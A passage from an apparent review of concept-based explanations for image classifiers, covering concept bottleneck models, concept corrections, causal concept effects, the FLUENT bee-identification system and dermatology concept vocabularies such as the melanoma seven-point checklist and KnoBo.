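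The task in the second benchmark is to decide whether a Sudoku board is valid. Each of its 27 concepts is true if a particular row, column or block contains every digit exactly once, and the board is valid only if all 27 are true. The researchers can vary the handwriting, the resolution and the number of distracting pencil marks without changing the rule.

They compared an ordinary network with the standard CBM, the CEM and two further designs:

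- The probabilistic CBM (ProbCBM) represents each concept by a probability distribution over vectors.
- The energy-based CBM (ECBM) trains one encoding of the image to predict both the concepts and the class.

To imitate a real project, they also trained each design on an incomplete vocabulary that listed six kinds of feet, while the test robots had ten kinds. They then calculated the leakage score of Parisini and colleagues for these models. The ECBM scored 0.0017, far better than the standard CBM (0.0523), the CEM (0.0982) and the ProbCBM (0.1084).

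The ECBM's leakage score is low because, until a user corrects a concept, the model predicts the class from the image encoding without using its concept predictions. Leakage measures surplus class information in the concept predictions, and there need not be any if the class is predicted without them. In the explanation "Glorp, because of the round head", both the class and the concept are predicted from the same encoding, but the concept plays no part in predicting the class. The explanation is therefore a post-hoc justification, even though the ECBM is called a bottleneck model, and the standard leakage measure gives this model the best score. The leakage scores come from a single training run, but this reason for the low score depends on the ECBM's design, not on the exact figures.

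### Correcting a concept by hand

Corrections do expose this kind of bypass. Take a simplified version of the arthritis model of Koh and colleagues, with two yes/no concepts and grades from 0 to 3:

$$\text{grade} = 0.4 + 1.2\,c_{\text{spur}} + 0.9\,c_{\text{narrow}}$$

For one x-ray, the detectors output 0.9 for a bone spur and 0.2 for a narrowed joint, so the grade is $0.4+1.08+0.18=1.66$. A radiologist sees that the supposed spur is an artefact and sets its score to 0. This removes the spur score's contribution of 1.08, and the grade falls to $0.4+0+0.18=0.58$.

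In their real x-ray model, Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections using the recorded labels. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. On the bird images, they corrected related attributes together, such as all the wing colours. Accuracy improved substantially, though they call the results optimistic, partly because they assumed that experts make no mistakes.

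Correcting a concept score to its true value can also make a prediction worse. Suppose joint training produces a spur score of 0.4 when there is no spur and 0.6 when there is one, and the final classifier multiplies the score by 6. A spur then normally adds 1.2 grades. If the detector misses a spur and the radiologist changes 0.4 to 1, the grade rises by 3.6 instead of 1.2. Koh and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem in a joint model that put little weight on concept accuracy, where error rose slightly when they supplied the true concepts.

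The robot results depend heavily on the design and the vocabulary. The table gives accuracy with the incomplete list of feet, before and after perfect corrections. The ordinary network reached 88% accuracy.

| Model | No corrections | Up to one concept per robot | All concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 77.6% | 83.5% | 85.7% |
| CEM | 85.8% | 88.0% | 87.6% |
| ProbCBM | 86.1% | 84.7% | 86.1% |
| ECBM | 74.0% | 72.5% | 84.3% |

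With the complete vocabulary, corrections raised the standard CBM's accuracy from 84.5% to 92.0%, above that of the ordinary network. The incomplete vocabulary omitted four kinds of feet, so corrections could not describe them. With this vocabulary, the fully corrected CBM correctly classified 77% of the robots with those feet and 92% of the others.

#### Giving a model its own answers

Skirzyński and colleagues also devised a control that separates the effect of correcting a concept score from the effect of overwriting it. They replaced some of a model's concept scores with the model's own yes/no answers. If the model had predicted antennae, for example, they replaced its antennae score with a "yes". This changed none of the answers, so a model that used only those answers should have given the same prediction.

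When CLIP had labelled the concepts, overwriting their scores made the predictions much worse. On the robots whose scores the researchers overwrote, the standard CBM's accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when its own yes/no answers replaced the scores and by 14.7 when the true answers did. The ECBM's accuracy fell by 44.5 and 43.2 points respectively, because overwriting any score makes it stop predicting from the image. In both models, most of the damage came from losing information that the yes/no answers did not contain. With the complete, correctly labelled vocabulary, the standard CBM lost no accuracy when given its own answers and gained 25.4 points when given the true ones.

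The benefit of corrections also depends on who or what makes them. A simulated expert and a language model were each correct on 80% of the concepts, but the expert's corrections gave the standard CBM 42% of the benefit of perfect ones, while the language model's gave it 11%. The language model did no better than chance at judging whether a robot had knees, the concept on which the CBM most often needed correction. When the researchers swapped the two sets of answers about knees, the benefits swapped too.

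### The causal concept effect

A correction starts from a score inside the model. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, start from the picture. They ask how the classifier's output would change, on average, if a concept were present and then absent in otherwise identical images:

$$\text{CaCE}(C,f) = \mathbb{E}_g\left[f(I)\mid do(C=1)\right] - \mathbb{E}_g\left[f(I)\mid do(C=0)\right]$$

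Here $I$ is an image, $f(I)$ is the classifier's score for the class, and $g$ is the process that makes images. The notation $do(C=1)$ means setting the concept to "present" and leaving everything else unchanged. This differs from collecting images that already contain the concept, because those images would also contain whatever usually appears with it.

Goyal and colleagues illustrate the difference with pictures of a single bar, where the class is the bar's orientation and the concept is its colour. Suppose 90 of 100 horizontal bars and 10 of 100 vertical bars are red, and the rest are green. A classifier that ignores colour and classifies orientation perfectly will label 90 of the 100 red bars "horizontal", but only 10 of the 100 green ones. Colour and output are strongly related, because the proportion labelled "horizontal" differs by $0.9-0.1=0.8$ between red and green bars. Yet recolouring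 a bar never changes its label, so the causal effect of colour is zero.

With enough training data, a real network learned to ignore colour in this 90/10 collection. The causal effect of colour was zero, but its TCAV score was 1.0. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the correlation distorted the score. If most of the red examples are horizontal, the vector for "red" will partly point towards "horizontal", and the class score will rise along that vector.

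The table compares the measures on other collections of bars. The simple difference is the gap in average output between red and green bars, measured without editing.

| Horizontal bars that are red | Vertical bars that are red | Causal effect | Simple difference | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
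| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The network used colour in the last three rows, and all three measures are well above zero there. A TCAV score is a share of images, so it need not equal the causal effect. The problem is in the first row, where the value of 0.76 suggests that the network relied on colour, although it ignored it.

The two can also disagree in the opposite direction. If making a bar red raised the "horizontal" score by 0.3 in half the pictures and lowered it by 0.3 in the rest, the average effect would be zero even though colour changed the score in every picture. An investigator can catch this by looking at the changes in individual pictures before averaging them.

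#### When nobody can make the edit

Bars drawn by a program are easy to recolour, but photographs are harder to edit. For photographs, Goyal and colleagues trained an image generator, a conditional variational autoencoder, to produce pairs of pictures that differ in one concept. They tested it on pictures of bathrooms and showers with a pasted object, where they could also make the exact edit and so measure the object's true effect on the classifier's output. When the object appeared in 99% of bathrooms and 1% of showers, the true effect was 0.694 and the generator's estimate was 0.651. A second version, which regenerated a real picture with the concept reversed, gave an estimate of only 0.345.

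The generator learns from the classifier's own training images, so it can bring back the circularity that the edit should remove. In the watermark example, a generator used to add a yellow belly might add the watermark too, since the training images never show one without the other. The watermark would then change the label, but the test would attribute the change to the belly. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that their generator is vulnerable to such correlations and suggest two checks. The estimated effect of the class itself should be large, and that of a meaningless random marker should be close to zero. On coloured digits, the estimates were 0.152 for the class, out of a possible 0.2 or so, and 0.003 for the random marker. They point out that passing these checks does not prove an estimate correct.

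### Do artificial images and edits tell us about real ones?

Yang and Kim concede that success on BAM does not guarantee correct explanations of natural photographs. They see it as an easier test, and expect that a method which fails it will probably fail harder ones. That seems right for false alarms. If a heat map highlights a pasted tag that the classifier ignores, there is little reason to trust it with subtler cues. Success is less informative, because a tag or a caption is unusually easy to name and see. TCAV had trouble with the blurred background, so results from the tag may not generalise.

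Planted cues have one advantage over editing a photograph after training. The classifier learned from pictures containing the cue, whereas a bird with its bill erased may be unlike anything in the training set.

Skirzyński and colleagues expect their findings to hold for real tasks that share the mechanism behind them, and they checked one finding on real images. On skin lesions with seven concepts labelled by clinicians, correcting up to five concepts raised a CBM's accuracy from 69.0% to 83.8%. A CBM trained on CLIP's labels started at 69.7% and fell to 60.0% after two corrections. On 25 bird species, with attributes recorded for each photograph, correcting every concept raised the accuracy of the CBM trained on human labels from 39.6% to 70.6% and lowered that of the CBM trained on CLIP's labels from 84.8% to 44.5%. The bird results come from a single run, but they agree with the robot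 results. The robot percentages can't be applied to birds or skin, but in all three cases, correcting concepts to their true values made models trained on machine labels less accurate.

An edit may also change more than the intended concept. The definition of the causal concept effect assumes that someone can alter one concept alone, which Goyal and colleagues note may be impossible when concepts exclude each other. Pasting an object into a scene also hides what was behind it, and the substituted bird attributes in SUB sometimes changed the rest of the bird. The best protection is a control that repeats the edit where it should have no effect. As such a control, Adebayo and colleagues added the same tag to images for a normal classifier and confirmed that its predictions rarely moved to the class in question. If the tag had changed predictions just by covering part of the x-ray, the normal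 classifier's predictions should have changed too.

### A working bottleneck with invalid detectors

As with the lookup detector, a final classifier can respond properly to every correction even if the detectors that feed it are invalid. In the arthritis example, if the "bone spur" detector responded to a hospital tag, the grade would still fall from 1.66 to 0.58 when the radiologist changed the detector's output from 0.9 to 0. The final classifier receives the same numbers whether the detector responds to bone spurs or to the tag.

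Fixing the final rule in advance doesn't solve this. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, study models that reach high accuracy with poor concepts even when the rule is given from the start. Suppose the rule is that an image belongs to class A if exactly one of two concepts is present. A model that gets both concepts wrong in every image will still classify every image correctly, since reversing both answers leaves the rule's result unchanged. Correcting only one concept would give the wrong class and reveal the problem. But a detector that had learned the hospital tag instead of the spur would pass that test wherever the two occur together, because there would be nothing to correct.

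To test the whole chain, an investigator must edit the picture and record both the concept score and the class. In the watermark example, they would paint the belly white and leave the watermark, then restore the belly and remove the watermark. The detector passes if the "yellow belly" score changes with the belly in both pictures, and the bottleneck passes too if the class changes with the score. A CBM that learned the watermark would fail the detector test, even if its final classifier responded well to corrections, because its score would stay high for the white belly and drop for the yellow one. For a separate explanation of an existing classifier, the investigator would also need to record that classifier's output.

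## A case study of expert rules for identifying bees

An expert can supply the words and rules of an explanation before anyone trains a classifier, which removes the most obvious source of circularity. FLUENT, the system Mirhaji and colleagues built to explain photographs of bees, takes this approach. Their paper documents its data in unusual detail, including duplicate image files, so readers can check which parts of the explanation don't depend on the classifier.

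FLUENT grew out of a project to teach volunteers. Native Bee Watch, a programme at Colorado State University, trains people to count bees in eight groups, such as bumble bees and hairy leg bees. These groups are categories for collecting data, not formal taxonomic names (Colorado State University Extension, *Bee Identification Review*, 2020). In *On the Role of Domain Experts in Creating Effective Tutoring Systems* (2025), Sreedharan, Sikes and colleagues, most of whom also worked on FLUENT, write that an entomologist can use the explanation "pinched waist" to check a wasp classifier, but a beginner may not know what a pinched waist looks like. They proposed that once a classifier has identified the insect, a program should search an expert's list for a rule that demonstrates the answer in the photograph.

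### How FLUENT chooses a rule

The bee version has four concepts and one rule for each of three groups:

- A bumble bee has a fuzzy body and no dense hair on its hind legs.
- A hairy leg bee has a fuzzy body and dense hair on its hind legs.
- A green metallic sweat bee has a green head and thorax and pollen on its hind legs, but no fuzzy body and no dense hair on its hind legs.

A pretrained backbone turns each photograph into features. One classifier predicts the group from these features, and a separate linear detector for each concept outputs "yes" or "no". The classifier and detectors all make mistakes, so Mirhaji and colleagues estimate their error rates from labelled images. They count how often each detector outputs "yes" when its concept is present and when it is absent, and how often the classifier gives each label to bees of each group.

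FLUENT then scores every rule. Write $\hat\ell$ for the predicted label, $\ell(r)$ for the group that rule $r$ belongs to, $\hat c_i$ for a detector's output and $c_i$ for the true state of the concept. The score of rule $r$ for image $x$ is

$$w(r,x) = \Pr(\hat\ell \mid \ell(r)) \sum_{c \,\models\, r}\ \prod_{i \in r} \Pr(\hat c_i \mid c_i)\,\Pr(c_i)$$

The product covers only the concepts the rule mentions, and the sum covers every combination of them that satisfies the rule. A rule with alternatives, such as "stripes or spots", has several such combinations, but each bee rule has just one. A rule's confidence is its score divided by the total for all the rules, and FLUENT selects the rule with the highest confidence.

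Suppose the classifier labels a photograph "bumble bee", and the detectors output "yes" for a fuzzy body and dense leg hair and "no" for pollen and green. Suppose also that each detector is right 90% of the time, whether or not its concept is present (an invented rate). Two thirds of the bees have fuzzy bodies and one third have dense leg hair, close to the proportions Mirhaji and colleagues used.

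| Factor | Bumble bee rule | Hairy leg bee rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a bee of this group gets the label "bumble bee" | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| Fuzzy body present, detector outputs "yes" | 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.60 | 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.60 |
| Dense leg hair, detector outputs "yes" | absent: 0.1 × 2/3 = 0.067 | present: 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.30 |
| Score | 0.0380 | 0.0054 |

The green bee rule scores close to zero, so the bumble bee rule is selected with a confidence of 88%. FLUENT's explanation would be that the bee has no dense hair on its hind legs, although the detector found dense hair there. Without the first row, which contains the predicted label, the concept detectors alone would give the bumble bee rule a score of 0.04 and the hairy leg bee rule a score of 0.18, and the latter would be selected with a confidence of about 82%.

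FLUENT also illustrates each concept in the winning rule. For a concept that should be present, it blacks out one patch of the photograph at a time and highlights the patch whose removal gives the lowest detector score. Some patch always gives the lowest score, so a highlight appears even if the concept is missing from the photograph. For a concept that should be absent, FLUENT retrieves the most similar reference photograph that contains the concept and highlights it there, so an explanation of a bumble bee may include a picture of another bee's hairy legs. The highlights depend only on the concept detectors and do not show what the classifier used.

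### Results on synthetic images

Mirhaji and colleagues first tested FLUENT on generated images with three made-up classes. Each image contains several abstract patterns on a tiled background. The 16 patterns are the concepts, and each class has two rules that involve eight concepts each. The program that generated the images recorded which patterns it used, so the correct rule is known for each of the 300 test images. The table shows four of the 12 backbones.

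| Backbone | Classifier accuracy | Concept accuracy | Correct rule | Rule's class matches predicted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 (DINO) | 99.7% | 92.8% | 96.7% | 100% |
| ConvNeXt V2-L, fine-tuned | 99.3% | 93.3% | 93.7% | 99.7% |
| ConvNeXt V2-L, not fine-tuned | 94.7% | 56.9% | 54.0% | 99.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 39.0% | 79.9% | 69.7% | 33.3% |

FLUENT can evidently find the right rule when the concept detectors are good. Rule accuracy also rose for all 12 backbones, and nearly doubled for ResNet-50, when each concept had 500 positive and 500 negative examples instead of 100 of each.

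The ResNet-50 classifier was correct on 39.0% of images, barely better than guessing among three classes, so its label had little influence on the scores. The selected rule belonged to the correct class for 85.3% of images. Mirhaji and colleagues present this as a case where concept evidence can correct a weak classifier. It is also clear evidence that the rule does not describe the classifier's reasoning, because a rule for one class cannot explain why the classifier chose another. FLUENT keeps the classifier's label in its output, so on two thirds of these images it would display that label beside a rule for a different class.

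### Agreement that the formula builds in

The ConvNeXt without fine-tuning had the opposite problem. Its concept detectors were right 56.9% of the time on tests where guessing would give 50%, yet the selected rule belonged to the predicted class for 99.3% of images. FLUENT chose the correct rule for only 54.0% of images, while choosing at random between the two rules for the class it selected would have given 47%.

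The formula explains why. Let $E(r)$ be the part of the score that comes from the concepts. For two rules,

$$\frac{w(r_1,x)}{w(r_2,x)} = \frac{\Pr(\hat\ell \mid \ell(r_1))}{\Pr(\hat\ell \mid \ell(r_2))} \times \frac{E(r_1)}{E(r_2)}$$

When the classifier is accurate, the first ratio strongly favours rules of the predicted class. In the invented example, it favours the bumble bee by about 32 to 1, while the second ratio, which comes from the concepts, favours the hairy leg bee by only 4.5 to 1. When the concept detectors are nearly uninformative, the second ratio has little effect, and the class of the rule depends almost entirely on the label. A user who saw the rules match the labels 99 times out of 100 might think this confirmed both, but they match mostly because the formula uses the label to choose the rule.

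The circularity is partial, though. Unlike a lookup that always returns a rule of the predicted class, FLUENT can disagree with the classifier when the concept evidence is strong enough, and it often did so on photographs of bees.

### Results on bees

The bee test uses 600 field photographs of six species, divided into three groups of 200. Each group has one rule, so choosing the wrong rule always means choosing the wrong group.

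| Backbone | Classifier accuracy | Concept accuracy | Correct rule | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B (IN-22k) | 99.7% | 97.7% | 98.2% | 0.947 |
| ConvNeXt V2-L, fine-tuned | 99.7% | 96.4% | 85.8% | 0.967 |
| ViT-B/16 (DINO) | 97.7% | 96.2% | 84.3% | 0.927 |
| ResNet-50 | 91.2% | 85.5% | 87.8% | 0.770 |
| ConvNeXt V2-L, not fine-tuned | 63.3% | 68.3% | 43.8% | 0.633 |

The rules were less accurate than the classifier for all 12 backbones, by 1.5 to 21.8 percentage points. With the fine-tuned ConvNeXt, the classifier identified 598 photographs correctly and the rule 515. The two disagreed on 83 photographs, so the classifier had the correct group every time they disagreed.

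Mirhaji and colleagues suggest that the detectors do worse on field photographs than on the curated pictures used to estimate their error rates, because a leg may be hidden or carry no pollen that day. FLUENT would then overestimate the detectors' reliability. It probably also underestimated the classifier's, because the classifier's error rates came from a larger pool of photographs, on which the fine-tuned ConvNeXt was 95.4% accurate, compared with 99.7% on the 600 that FLUENT had to explain.

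These errors were hard to detect from the confidence scores. The fine-tuned ConvNeXt had the highest mean confidence of all 12 backbones, 0.967, but was less accurate than ResNet-50, whose mean confidence was 0.770. Across the backbones, confidence and rule accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.64, down from 0.92 on the synthetic images. Confidence measures only how a rule compares with the other rules. This version has no rule for honey bees, but given an image of one, FLUENT would still divide 100% confidence among its three rules.

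### Independence at each of the five places

The words and rules come closest to being independent. Mason, a co-author of FLUENT, started Native Bee Watch in 2016. *Native Bee Watch* (2018), a field guide for volunteers by Mason, Kondratieff and Seshadri, describes the same three groups by similar features. They adapted much of the guide from a Californian one published in 2010, so the vocabulary was in use long before FLUENT. But each rule belongs to one group and lists only features of the insect. If the classifier relied on the kind of flower under the bee, none of the rules could include it.

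The concept labels for the evaluation are not independent, because they depend only on the group, like the species labels for birds. Every green metallic bee is labeled as having pollen on its hind legs, and every bumble bee as having none. The field guide by Mason and colleagues contradicts both assumptions. It describes only "most" green metallic bees as carrying pollen on their hind legs, and it includes a photograph of a bumble bee's pollen basket. *Biology, Genetic Diversity, and Conservation of Wild Bees in Tree Fruit Orchards*, a review of orchard bees, also notes that male bees do not gather pollen and lack the structures for carrying it. A perfect pollen detector would therefore often contradict these labels.

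The labels also make the bee test easy to pass by circular means. Like the lookup detector for birds, a program could ignore the concept detectors and return the rule for the predicted group. With the fine-tuned ConvNeXt, it would score 99.7%, well above FLUENT's 85.8%, and it would also beat FLUENT with each of the other 11 backbones. Rule accuracy on bees is therefore not evidence that a program detected fuzzy bodies or green heads. The concept detectors may be better than this test can measure, because they learned from separate sets of positive and negative examples, with between 929 and 1,160 pictures per concept.

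Of the 577 entries in the concept tests, 21 duplicate a picture used to train the detector for the same concept. The direct effect is small. Nine of the duplicates are among the 141 entries for green heads, and if the fine-tuned ConvNeXt's detector got all nine right, removing them would lower its accuracy from 98.6% to 98.5%. Crops and other views of the same bee could matter more, but a search for identical files misses them. The classifier and the detectors may also share a source, since Sreedharan and colleagues had proposed training both on data from public repositories such as iNaturalist, where people post wildlife sightings.

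The classifier and the detectors share their network features. The risk is smaller than in a network trained from the start to separate bee groups, because Mirhaji and colleagues meant to keep the pretrained backbone fixed, though they report that they did not quite succeed. In the two ResNets they inspected, the learned weights were unchanged, but the running averages that the network uses to rescale its activations had all changed. As with the timestamps in the skin images, a detector may detect green heads from these features even if the classifier does not use green heads.

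The overlap is greatest for the test images. All 600 have identical copies among the 8,125 photographs used to estimate the classifier's error rates, so the test labels helped set the scoring formula. The numerical effect is probably slight here too, since removing the copies would lower the fine-tuned ConvNeXt's accuracy on that pool from 95.4% to about 95.1%. The overlap with the training data is more serious, because 447 of the 600 test images appear to come from the same sightings as training photographs. Two pictures of one bee on one flower share the light, the background and the camera, so the classifier's 99.7% accuracy on the test images may not hold for new bees.

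### What FLUENT's authors claim

Nearly all of these problems are known because Mirhaji and colleagues looked for and reported them. They describe bee rule accuracy as agreement with templates rather than recovery of visible concepts, and they do not treat the confidence scores as calibrated. They present the rule as an interpretation of the predictions, not as the classifier's own reasoning. By their account, FLUENT produces justifications, and it would be unfair to fault it for failing at something they say it does not do.

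Justifications suit the original purpose, because a volunteer learning to recognise hairy leg bees needs a reliable rule and a clear picture of a hairy leg. But the justification still has to be true of the bee in the picture. If FLUENT highlights a patch of bare leg as pollen because the label was "green metallic bee", it teaches the volunteer something false. The bee test cannot measure how often this happens, and Mirhaji and colleagues have not yet completed a study with learners.

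The wider project could also make future labels less independent. In a 2023 poster, *An AI Tutoring System for Pollinator Conservation Community Science Training*, Sreedharan, Zarestky and colleagues planned to use volunteers' observations to train the tutoring system further. If volunteers learn the rules from FLUENT and then label the photographs that train its next version, mistakes in its lessons could end up in its training data.

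### A cleaner repetition

The most valuable change would be to label the concepts in each photograph. People who do not know the predicted group should record what they see, with "not visible" as a possible answer. The photographs should include males and bees without pollen. The correct rule would then no longer follow from the group alone. Some photographs would satisfy none of the three rules, so the expert would need to add rules for them or FLUENT would need a way to report that no rule fits.

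The researchers would also need to split the data by sighting rather than by file, so that all the photographs of one bee go into the same set. Training, estimating error rates and the final test should each use a different set. The published figures come from one training run per backbone, so several runs would show how much the results vary by chance.

The rule score should leave out the predicted label, so that agreement with the classifier is no longer built in. Deleting the label from the current formula would not be enough, because the formula can favour short rules. For example, if all four detectors are right about a green metallic bee, the green bee rule scores 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.0162 without the label, using the invented error rates from before. The bumble bee rule scores higher, at 0.067 × 0.6 ≈ 0.04, although the detector found no fuzzy body. The bumble bee rule leaves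 out pollen and green, so neither lowers its score.

In *Don't be fooled* (2023), Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath describe a related danger for explanations that highlight parts of the input. An explanation computed for one class can leave out evidence against that class and so make it look more likely than it is. In their example, a patient has a 55% chance of returning to hospital, but appears to have an 80% chance when the explanation drops the word "denies" from "denies chest pain".

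Mirhaji and colleagues derive a version of their score that avoids this by counting every detector's output for every rule. When a rule does not mention a concept, this version multiplies the rule's score by the overall probability of that detector's output. In the example, the pollen and green detectors each have a 0.367 probability of outputting "yes", so the bumble bee rule falls to 0.04 × 0.367 × 0.367 = 0.0054 and the green bee rule scores highest. Their experiments used the simpler score, so the full version's performance on the bees is still unknown.

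Even with these changes, agreement between rule and label would show only that two separate readings of the photograph lead to the same group. To find out whether the classifier relies on a green head, the researchers would have to recolour the head and see whether the predicted label changes.

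## Medical vocabularies and the clinicians who use them

Dermatologists named the warning signs of melanoma long before anyone trained a network to look for it, so nobody can have chosen the names to make a classifier look good. Unlike the bee rules in FLUENT, these signs also have published scoring systems and measurements of how well experts agree on them.

Explanations in these terms are still less common than heat maps and similar pictures. *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools*, a systematic review, found 26 papers on explainable AI for skin cancer. Of these, 17 used image-based explanations and 8 used text explanations with concepts familiar to dermatologists.

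### The seven-point checklist

Dermatologists examine moles through a dermatoscope, a magnifier that reveals structures below the surface of the skin. The seven-point checklist, published in 1998, helps less experienced users decide whether a mole might be melanoma. The review *Dermoscopy of Melanoma and Non-melanoma Skin Cancers* lists three major signs worth two points each and four minor signs worth one point each.

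| Sign | Roughly what it looks like | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Atypical network | An uneven mesh of brown lines | 2 |
| Blue-whitish veil | A hazy blue-white patch | 2 |
| Atypical vascular pattern | Irregular blood vessels | 2 |
| Irregular dots or globules | Dark spots of uneven size or spacing | 1 |
| Irregular streaks | Lines at part of the edge | 1 |
| Irregular blotches | Dark areas without structure, off centre | 1 |
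| Regression structures | Scar-like white or peppery grey areas | 1 |

The usual threshold for suspicion is three points. Suppose a dermatologist finds an atypical network and irregular streaks but none of the other signs. The score is $2 + 1 = 3$, so the mole is suspicious. A colleague who considers the streaks regular gives it 2, and it is not. No single sign is enough, but a major sign with any other sign is, and so are three minor ones. (A different seven-point checklist, reproduced in *Melanoma Skin Cancer*, scores clinical features such as a change in size or itching.)

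In classifier terms, the checklist is a concept bottleneck with seven yes/no concepts and a final rule that people wrote in advance. Like the fixed rule on the Elements images, this rule cannot adapt to a detector's mistakes.

Carrera, Marchetti and colleagues (2016), in *Validity and Reliability of Dermoscopic Criteria Used to Differentiate Nevi From Melanoma*, note, however, that experts tend to reach a diagnosis without structured criteria, and that simplified methods like this checklist were meant for novices. When an expert cites the checklist to a student, the reasons may themselves be an after-the-fact justification of the diagnosis.

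### How far dermatologists agree on the signs

Carrera and colleagues recruited participants through the International Dermoscopy Society's website and asked them to mark the signs in images of 477 lesions, of which 119 were melanomas and the rest nevi (ordinary moles). They analysed answers from 130 people, of whom just over half were dermatologists and 93% used dermoscopy regularly. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, participants' agreement was 0.34 for the blue-white veil, 0.26 for atypical vessels, 0.21 for atypical network and 0.11 for regression.

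A smaller group of specialists agreed more closely. *Concordance analysis of dermoscopic features between five observers* (Rodríguez-Lomba, Lozano-Masdemont and colleagues, 2022) compared five observers from dermatology departments in Madrid, who judged 200 images without knowing the diagnoses. Agreement on the seven checklist signs ranged from 0.35 for the veil to 0.47 for regression. Agreement on regression had been very low in the international study, so shared training probably matters a great deal.

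The Madrid figures are values of Fleiss' kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often two observers agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. For the atypical network, kappa was 0.42. Suppose two dermatologists each mark an atypical network in 30% of lesions. They would agree by chance on $0.3^2 + 0.7^2 = 58\%$ of lesions, so a kappa of 0.42 would mean they agree on about 76%. When one marks a network, the other would mark it only 59% of the time.

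A detector that copied one of these dermatologists perfectly would be 76% accurate by the other's labels, while a detector that never reported a network would be 70% accurate. So a mediocre score against expert labels doesn't prove that a detector is bad. A score far above the level at which experts agree is more worrying because, as with the bird attributes, the labels may follow from something easier to detect than the sign, such as the diagnosis.

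As with machine labels, consistent differences do more harm than random ones. If the dermatologist who labels most of the melanomas calls almost every dark mesh atypical, the detector will learn that habit. Even an uncertain answer can be related to the diagnosis. Carrera and colleagues' participants could not judge the symmetry of the outline in 2.5% of evaluations of melanomas, compared with 0.7% for nevi. If a dataset records "unable to determine" as "absent", it will contain more of these errors for melanomas.

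Experts also agree more about diagnoses than about the signs used to make them. *Dermoscopy of pigmented skin lesions* describes an online meeting where 40 experienced dermoscopists assessed 108 lesions. Agreement was fair to good for all the diagnostic methods but poor for most individual criteria. Two experts can evidently reach the same diagnosis from different signs, so a correct diagnosis is weak evidence that the listed signs are present.

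Although it is an expert vocabulary, the checklist also omits architectural disorder, an untidy overall arrangement of colours and structures, which was one of the most useful signs in Carrera and colleagues' data. The odds of melanoma were 6.6 times as high with marked disorder as with none, and agreement on the sign was relatively good (0.43).

### Expert labels, medical captions and textbooks

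Having dermatologists label images is the most direct way to bring their knowledge into a classifier's explanations. SkinCon, a 2022 dataset, contains photographs of skin disease that dermatologists labelled with clinical terms. The labels describe individual pictures, which avoids the main fault of the species-level bird labels. But experts' time is expensive, and disagreements between experts affect any work that uses their labels.

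MONET (2024) is a vision-language model like CLIP, but for dermatology. According to *Synthesized clinical notes enable training robust multimodal AI models*, its developers trained it on 105,550 pairs of images and texts from textbooks and PubMed, a database of medical papers. The trained model can score how well any skin image matches any clinical phrase.

MONET's training texts were written for readers of medical literature, independently of the classifier that a developer wants to explain. But a caption often names the disease as well as its signs. A model trained on such captions could learn to recognise melanoma and give a high score to every phrase that usually accompanies it, which would be like looking up a bird's attributes from its species. Derm1M, a newer model of the same type, combines an image network suited to fine skin patterns with a text network trained on biomedical papers.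 Better handling of clinical terms may make its labels more accurate, but the model could still infer the signs from the diagnosis.

A third approach takes the words from medical texts and trains the detectors on separate images. Yang, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts*, call their version KnoBo, for "knowledge-enhanced bottlenecks". They build it in three steps:

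1. GPT-4 reads passages retrieved from medical documents, such as 5.5 million PubMed articles, and writes concepts as questions, such as "Is there ground-glass opacity?". The search starts from the class names, and each new concept becomes another search query until there are 150.
2. A second language model reads the clinical reports that accompany a separate collection of 377,110 chest x-rays and records whether each report implies each concept. A linear detector for each concept learns from these labels.
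3. A linear classifier learns to predict the diagnosis from the detectors' outputs, with a penalty for weights that contradict medical knowledge.

For the penalty, a language model decides whether each concept should count for (+1) or against (−1) each diagnosis. With $N$ diagnoses, $N_C$ concepts and weights $W$, the penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prior}} = \frac{1}{N \cdot N_C}\,\lVert \tanh(W) - W_{\text{prior}} \rVert_1$$

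The tanh function maps each weight to a value between −1 and 1. If ground-glass opacity should count as evidence for an infection, a weight of 0.5 adds 0.54 to the sum and a weight of −0.5 adds 1.46. The classifier can still learn the wrong sign, but only if the training images support it strongly enough.

KnoBo's skin version depends less on clinicians than its name suggests. Yang and colleagues had no large set of skin images with written reports, so they asked GPT-4V, a multimodal model, to caption 56,590 images. None of these images are in the test sets, but the concept labels still come from a machine. The search for words also begins with the class names, so every concept on the list will tend to suit some diagnosis.

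### Ten tests with a reversed shortcut

Yang and colleagues tested KnoBo on ten sets of images, each with a built-in shortcut. In one set, all the training images with one diagnosis came from patients of one sex, and all those with the other diagnosis came from patients of the other sex. The test images had the reverse pairing, so a classifier that relied only on the patient's sex would be right on all images like those in training and wrong on all the reversed ones.

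The table compares KnoBo with ViT-L/14, a standard image network fine-tuned in the ordinary way. "Same" means held-out images with the same pairing as in training. Guessing would score 50%.

| Images and shortcut | ViT-L/14, same | ViT-L/14, reversed | KnoBo, same | KnoBo, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray, sex | 97.0% | 30.9% | 88.6% | 78.6% |
| X-ray, age | 97.4% | 3.2% | 88.8% | 38.8% |
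| X-ray, patient's position | 99.7% | 2.7% | 95.7% | 45.3% |
| X-ray, race | 89.4% | 48.2% | 84.0% | 79.0% |
| X-ray, source dataset | 99.9% | 0.1% | 91.6% | 52.3% |
| Skin, sex | 92.0% | 69.0% | 84.0% | 79.7% |
| Skin, age | 95.0% | 61.3% | 88.0% | 67.7% |
| Skin, site on the body | 94.8% | 38.3% | 80.7% | 58.8% |
| Skin, skin colour | 96.9% | 59.2% | 89.2% | 75.8% |
| Skin, hospital | 99.2% | 10.0% | 88.2% | 77.5% |

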